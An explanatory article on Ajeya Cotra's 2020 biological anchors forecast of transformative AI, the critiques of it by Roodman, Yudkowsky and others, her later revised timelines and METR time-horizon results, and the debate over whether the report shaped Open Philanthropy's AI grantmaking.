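
The 2045 date uses only the median of the medium-horizon anchor, so it means roughly a 50% chance by then if that anchor is right. With a weight of 30%, the anchor would add 15 percentage points to the overall probability for 2045. For each year, the full model adds up the contributions from every anchor.

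### The 2020 results

According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra estimated a probability of about 15% that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, with a median of about 2050, and in 2022 she moved the median up to 2040. Karnofsky had estimated in 2016 that the probability by 2036 was at least 10%, so Cotra's figure supported the belief the foundation was already acting on.

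These were judgments informed by the model, whose direct output was slightly different. Epoch AI lists that output as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052 or 2053, depending on the version, and the probability by 2036 was near 20%. Strictly, these are the chances that someone could afford the computation. Cotra thought they were too high for the near future because of other obstacles, such as regulation or a lack of suitable data or training environments. She thought they were too low for later decades, because by then researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI.

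She thought the brain's computing power affected the result most, followed by the horizon length. During the interview, she also tried changing other inputs. With no algorithmic progress, the probability for 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%. With spending that doubled every year, it rose to 25%. If companies had already been willing to spend $100 billion on a training run instead of $1 billion, the probability within five years would have risen from 3% to 10%.

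The weights affected the probabilities for early dates more than the median. When Cotra weighted all the anchors equally, the probability of transformative AI within 30 years hardly changed, but the probabilities for the next five and ten years were quite different. She had the most confidence in the median. The model was therefore weakest on the chance of an early arrival, which the foundation cared about more and which had prompted the research.

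Another difficulty is that someone could have done much the same calculation in 1960. The estimate of the brain's computing power would have been similar, but algorithms were far worse, so the forecaster would have had to guess how far they fell short of nature. Cotra responded by making the range for model size wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress either way made little difference. This protects the result from small timing errors, but it does not show that 2020 was the right year to add a factor of ten.

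Karnofsky summarized the biological anchors report for general readers in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes. He called its forecast the most informative he knew of for transformative AI, but said its many assumptions and uncertain estimates made it less reliable.

### Roodman's objection to averaging

David Roodman, an economist at the foundation, reviewed an earlier draft in April 2020. His main criticism concerned how Cotra combined the anchors. A 2022 forum post, *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, reproduces his summary.

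Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors' probability distributions. Roodman pointed out that the anchors all estimate the same quantity, the compute needed to train a transformative model. In standard Bayesian reasoning, someone with several uncertain measurements of one quantity multiplies the distributions and rescales the result so the probabilities add up to one. He argued that averaging throws away the information that all the measurements should agree.

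In an invented example, two anchors have equal weight. Both are bell curves with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, one centered on 10³⁰ FLOP and the other on 10³⁶ FLOP.

| | Averaged | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Two humps, near 10³⁰ and 10³⁶ | One hump, at 10³³ |
| Standard deviation | 3.6 orders of magnitude | 1.4 orders of magnitude |
| Chance that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough | 25% | 2% |

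Both methods give a median of 10³³. But multiplying makes that value the most likely one, even though it is fairly unlikely under each anchor. It also nearly eliminates the chance of an early arrival. For a funder interested mainly in that chance, the choice of method could matter more than any single input.

Multiplying makes sense if the anchors are like two thermometers in the same room, and averaging makes sense if they are rival accounts of how transformative AI will first be built, only one of which can be true. Commenters on the forum post, not Cotra, argued for the second view, noting that short and long horizons cannot both describe the first transformative model. Her report supports their reading, since it defines each weight as the probability that the compute required would follow that anchor's distribution. The July version kept the average.

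Simply multiplying the anchors would also have treated them as independent measurements, making the result look more certain than it was. Most of them reuse the same estimate of the brain's computing power, so an error in that estimate would affect them together.

Roodman wanted Cotra to look for the most plausible way to reconcile the anchors, which did not have to be mechanical multiplication. He proposed a single model with two levels of training. The inner level trains one network, much as an animal learns during its life. The outer level adjusts the network's design between training runs, as researchers do and as evolution did with brains. The model would have treated lifetime learning and evolution as parts of one process, instead of as competing estimates of the computation required.

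### Forecasts that ignored the brain

In his review of 2020, Karnofsky listed two other reports alongside Cotra's and Carlsmith's. Neither of these two used biology, and Cotra treated their approaches as sanity checks on her own.

Tom Davidson's report, drafted in 2020 and published in March 2021, asked what someone should believe who knew almost nothing about AI except how long people had been trying to build artificial general intelligence and how much effort they had put in. He called the answer a "semi-informative prior". In a simple version, the forecaster gives the project a 1-in-300 chance of success in its first year, 1 in 301 after one failure, 1 in 302 after two, and so on. After 64 years of failure, the chance of success in the next 16 is:

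16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16) ≈ 4%

Davidson also measured effort by the number of researchers and the amount of computation. Both were growing quickly, so each new year added more effort than a typical past year. His central estimate was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. Cotra's 15% is toward the top of that range. The starting chance is a judgment, but Davidson's estimates show that the probability can be high enough to worry about even after a long record of failure.

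Roodman's report, published in 2020, was about economic growth. Cotra's definition requires the world economy to grow ten times as fast as it does now, which seems implausible after a century of steady growth. Roodman fitted a model to estimates of world output over roughly 12,000 years and found that growth had tended to speed up as the economy got larger. The model's median projection reached infinite output in 2047, which he did not take literally because infinite output is impossible. Cotra concluded from his work that much faster growth was compatible with the long-run record. However, the model fit the last hundred years poorly, and economists asked about growth up to 2100 typically expected around 2% a year.

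## Criticism, revised forecasts and the effect on the foundation, 2021 to 2026

Roodman had objected to the way Cotra combined her anchors. In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that she should not have used biological anchors at all. Karnofsky replied to the essay, and in February 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in *Biological Anchors*.

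### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky began with a failed forecast by the AI scientist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, when he expected computers to match the brain's processing power. Computers reached that level two years early, but human-level AI had still not arrived by 2010. Cotra could answer that Moravec had left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky thought the more basic mistake was to base the forecast on the brain's processing power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. People know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computation, and Yudkowsky argued that this ignorance gave no reason to expect them to need similar amounts of it.

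He also objected to Cotra's treatment of algorithmic progress as a steady reduction in the computation required. He calculated that, at her rate, algorithms should have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers should therefore have been able to reproduce any AI system of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and 50 times the computing power, which he thought was plainly false. New approaches had made those systems possible, and he expected another to produce human-level AI, probably sooner than Cotra's model implied.

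Karnofsky responded to the comparison with watts by saying he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, and if machines had started to show insect-like abilities at roughly insect-level power. He thought computation was a better measure with similar properties. He agreed that a new approach might well appear, but said deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the past decade, and he saw no basis for confidence that something else would replace it by 2040.

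This is a reasonable defense of using computation to measure progress, but a weaker defense of using the brain as the target, because AI could improve steadily as computation increases and still need far more or far less of it than a brain does.

Paul Christiano offered evidence from computer chess on the algorithms question. He estimated that with modern software, someone could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold, so hardware seems to have mattered more. But he added that old chess software basically cannot reach the standard of 2015 on any amount of hardware, and by that measure software mattered far more. No existing program can do what transformative AI would do either, so his second comparison seems closer to Yudkowsky's question.

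They also argued over "Platt's law", the half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's model had put it 32 years away. Karnofsky replied that people who saw this pattern in old forecasts were ignoring the outliers. When the forecaster Matthew Barnett fitted a line to the data, the law matched it poorly. The match improved after he dropped every forecast beyond 2100, though the median was then 25 years. Yudkowsky's own forecast was harder to check because he declined to give probabilities and said only that his behavior seemed to imply a median well before 2050.

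Alexander found Yudkowsky's two main arguments persuasive, but still gave the report some weight. Natural and human designs usually differed in efficiency by only a few orders of magnitude, and the researcher Carl Shulman had impressed him with the suggestion that new approaches tend to appear once the hardware exists to experiment with them. Cotra's date was close to what he already believed, so he hardly changed his mind. He also doubted that the date mattered much to funders, because anyone with a promising alignment project could already get money for it, whether it would take five years or thirty.

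### Cotra's later forecasts

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% in the original report to 35%, and put the probability by 2030 at 15%. Her forecast changed partly because she was now using a lower threshold for transformative AI, namely AI that could automate AI research. She also thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough, and deep learning had kept improving without meeting an obvious obstacle.

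By 2026 Cotra was working at METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, and was forecasting a more specific milestone, the full automation of AI research and development. She counted it as reached if the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, posted in March 2026, she gave this about a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and thought it much more likely within three to five years.

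This does not give a new median for transformative AI as she defined it in 2020, because automated research would still have to speed up the whole economy. But in a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin about AI companies' safety plans, she said there was a "pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 would differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers.

The title of Cotra's March post refers to her underestimate of AI models' "time horizon". METR defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes about half the time. In January Cotra had expected the best model to reach 24 hours on software tasks by the end of 2026. In February METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March it fixed a bug and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra then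 raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

Cotra attributed part of her mistake to a rule of thumb that horizons double about twice a year. In 2025 they doubled about every 3.5 months, a pace that would have implied horizons of about 54 hours by the end of 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

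### Which assumptions failed

Cotra's 2020 model had no input for time horizons, so METR's results cannot directly confirm or refute it. The model's assumptions about money, hardware and algorithms are easier to check. In early 2026 Alexander returned to the report on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, using a comparison that John Crox had made in 2025 with Epoch AI's data.

Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of computation. In 2020, when the largest known training runs had cost a few million dollars at most, she expected a $1 billion run by 2025. A panel of "superforecasters", people with strong records on other subjects, did much worse. In 2022 they expected the largest run to cost only $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. However, Cotra did not account for the growth that came as companies began to train their models for longer.

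Cotra's large error was in algorithmic progress. She had expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%, which means it tripled each year. Physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year, so "effective" computation, which combines the two, grew 10.7-fold. Astral Codex Ten also gives 3.6-fold as the effective growth Cotra expected. The repeated number may be a mistake, so the comparison for algorithms alone is safer.

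Cotra had researched this input least. Her main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with a halving time of two to three and a half years, because researchers cannot directly optimize for a task that no system can yet do. Later research showed that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover, than on easy ones like AlexNet's. Even the 16-month figure would have been too slow, since tripling efficiency every year halves the computation needed in less than eight months.

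Correcting the rate alone is not enough, because Cotra also capped the total improvement. The caps ranged from 100-fold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors to 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor, according to a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a challenge to the foundation that Yudkowsky posted in December 2025. At the measured rate, five years of progress would be 243-fold, which exceeds the lowest caps.

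The medium-horizon anchor, with a cap of a thousandfold, shows how much this matters. The table below repeats the earlier worked example for that anchor and changes only the algorithmic progress:

| Algorithmic progress | Year the largest budget is enough |
|---|---|
| Requirement halves every two and a half years | 2045 |
| Requirement falls threefold a year, up to a thousandfold | 2045 |
| Requirement falls threefold a year, with no cap | About 2033 |

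In the middle row, algorithmic progress reaches the cap in 2026, and cheaper hardware and bigger budgets have to close the rest of the gap. The full model would respond more, because it includes lower requirements that can be met sooner. But the example suggests that the cap, for which Cotra had almost no evidence, mattered as much as the rate.

Besides these errors in its inputs, the model had structural faults. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety group Apollo Research, pointed out that it used single values instead of ranges for the rates of algorithmic and hardware progress, which made the result look too certain. Astral Codex Ten notes that Cotra's forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026.

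The model also left out the help AI would give to AI research before becoming transformative. Tom Davidson added this in a 2023 report for the foundation, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. Davidson's version gave 2030 when Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into it.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection is harder to settle. Astral Codex Ten judged that the kind of shift he predicted had not happened by early 2026, and that AI had improved fairly smoothly with computation, as Cotra expected. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come before 2050 one way or another, and most forecasters had moved closer to his view.

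The same article treats the short-horizon anchor as refuted because models can already do tasks that take people a few seconds. This seems to confuse Cotra's horizon, the length of a data point in training, with METR's, the length of a task that the finished model can do. A model trained mostly on short data points might still learn to do long tasks, and if so, her longer-horizon anchors overestimated the computation needed.

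Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, recalled in the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that he had replaced Cotra's inputs with his own and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked what use a model was if it could give either 2030 or 2050, since people might choose the inputs that matched their intuition. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Both could be right, because the model makes it easier to see where two forecasters disagree but could not show in 2020 which of them had the better inputs.

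No one has yet shown that Cotra's date is wrong. Yudkowsky (2025) posted the same challenge on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Barnett noted that her definition required world economic growth to increase tenfold. Barnett's own median by that strict standard was still around 2045.

### Did the report make the foundation more urgent?

The simplest argument against a large effect is the order of events. Open Philanthropy recommended the $7.7 million for MIRI in February 2020, seven months before Cotra posted her draft. Her work could still have had some earlier influence, since her colleagues could have heard her preliminary results. But her 15% estimate for 2036 was also close to the "at least 10%" on which the foundation had acted since 2016. An estimate of 1% might have changed much more, but one so near the existing view was more likely to protect the AI program from cuts than to justify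 a sudden expansion.

The foundation used the report. Karnofsky drew on it in 2021 for his "Most Important Century" essays, which argued that this century could be the most important in human history. The series included a guest post by Cotra on why deep learning systems might be hard to align. After finishing some of its timelines work, the worldview investigations team moved on to the risks themselves and their implications for current priorities, as Karnofsky had announced in his review of 2020. Joseph Carlsmith then drafted a report on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe, and Davidson studied whether AI could greatly speed up economic growth.

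These are effects on research and public argument. Neither Karnofsky's review of 2020 nor *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, by Karnofsky and Berger, attributes a change in any grant decision to Cotra's report.

The AI grants changed after 2020, when MIRI received nearly half of the money. The grants dated 2021 included more support for the Center for Human-Compatible AI and CSET, and a group of grants for research on adversarial robustness. Karnofsky and Berger also list a major grant to Redwood Research, an AI alignment organization, and another to MIT for its work on trends in AI and computing. The annual reviews name these recipients without giving the amounts, so they suggest that the program broadened but provide little evidence of how fast it grew.

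Some of this had ordinary explanations. The Center for Human-Compatible AI had received a five-year grant in August 2016, so it was due for renewal in 2021 regardless of what Cotra had concluded. CSET's first grant, however, was meant to last until early 2024. More money in 2021 looks like an expansion, though it could equally reflect satisfaction with CSET's work.

The foundation's total giving also doubled, from over $200 million in 2020 to over $400 million in 2021. Support for GiveWell's recommendations rose from $100 million to $300 million, about as much as the whole increase, so the doubling is little evidence for or against a change in the foundation's AI spending or its concern about AI. A richer funder might also spend more on AI without becoming more worried about it.

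Better language models are another possible cause, and their effect would have grown over time. Cotra's views moved further between 2020 and 2022 than the foundation's 2036 estimate had moved between 2016 and 2020. If two years of progress could bring her median forward by a decade, it could also have made her colleagues feel more urgency, even without her report.

### The dispute over who was influenced

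Yudkowsky believed the report had influenced the foundation in the opposite direction. He recalled staff telling him in person that Cotra's timelines and Carlsmith's risk estimate of roughly 5% were the foundation's view, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to be based on views like these. In his December 2025 challenge, he asked for evidence that anyone who had shorter timelines or was more pessimistic had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

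The replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* support part of his account. A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI while the foundation was funding it agreed that a median of about 30 years was a fair summary of the foundation's position around 2020. But he thought this estimate had made little difference to technical grants, because people who work on AI risk usually plan for the shorter timelines, which they have the best chance of influencing. Another commenter thought that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years and risks higher than 10%.

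William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, replied to Yudkowsky that people around the foundation generally expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He recalled that in 2017, close advisers to its staff had timelines of 10 to 20 years. If so, her report may have been less alarming than the conversations that shaped many of the foundation's decisions. All of this evidence is from memory, however, and much of it comes from people with ties to the foundation.

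One of the longest replies is evidently Karnofsky's, since its author had overseen the foundation's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022. He wrote that his views had been broadly stable for several years before November 2021, when he put the probability of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. He could have sympathized with an estimate as high as 50% for 2036, and anything from 10% to 50% had seemed to him plenty of reason to act urgently. He had also spent considerable time asking what the foundation should do if transformative AI were only ten, five or even three years away. By late 2025 he put the probability of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%.

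Karnofsky did not accept that a better forecast would have led to better grants. Many people with the shortest timelines had wanted the foundation to fund alignment research more aggressively and put less effort into policy, and he thought that following their advice would often have been worse. Such arguments did not persuade Yudkowsky, who compared the foundation to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will sink within a week, just as others are trying to get people into the lifeboats. He was partly complaining about the foundation's effect on other people's sense of urgency, which cannot be measured from its grant records.
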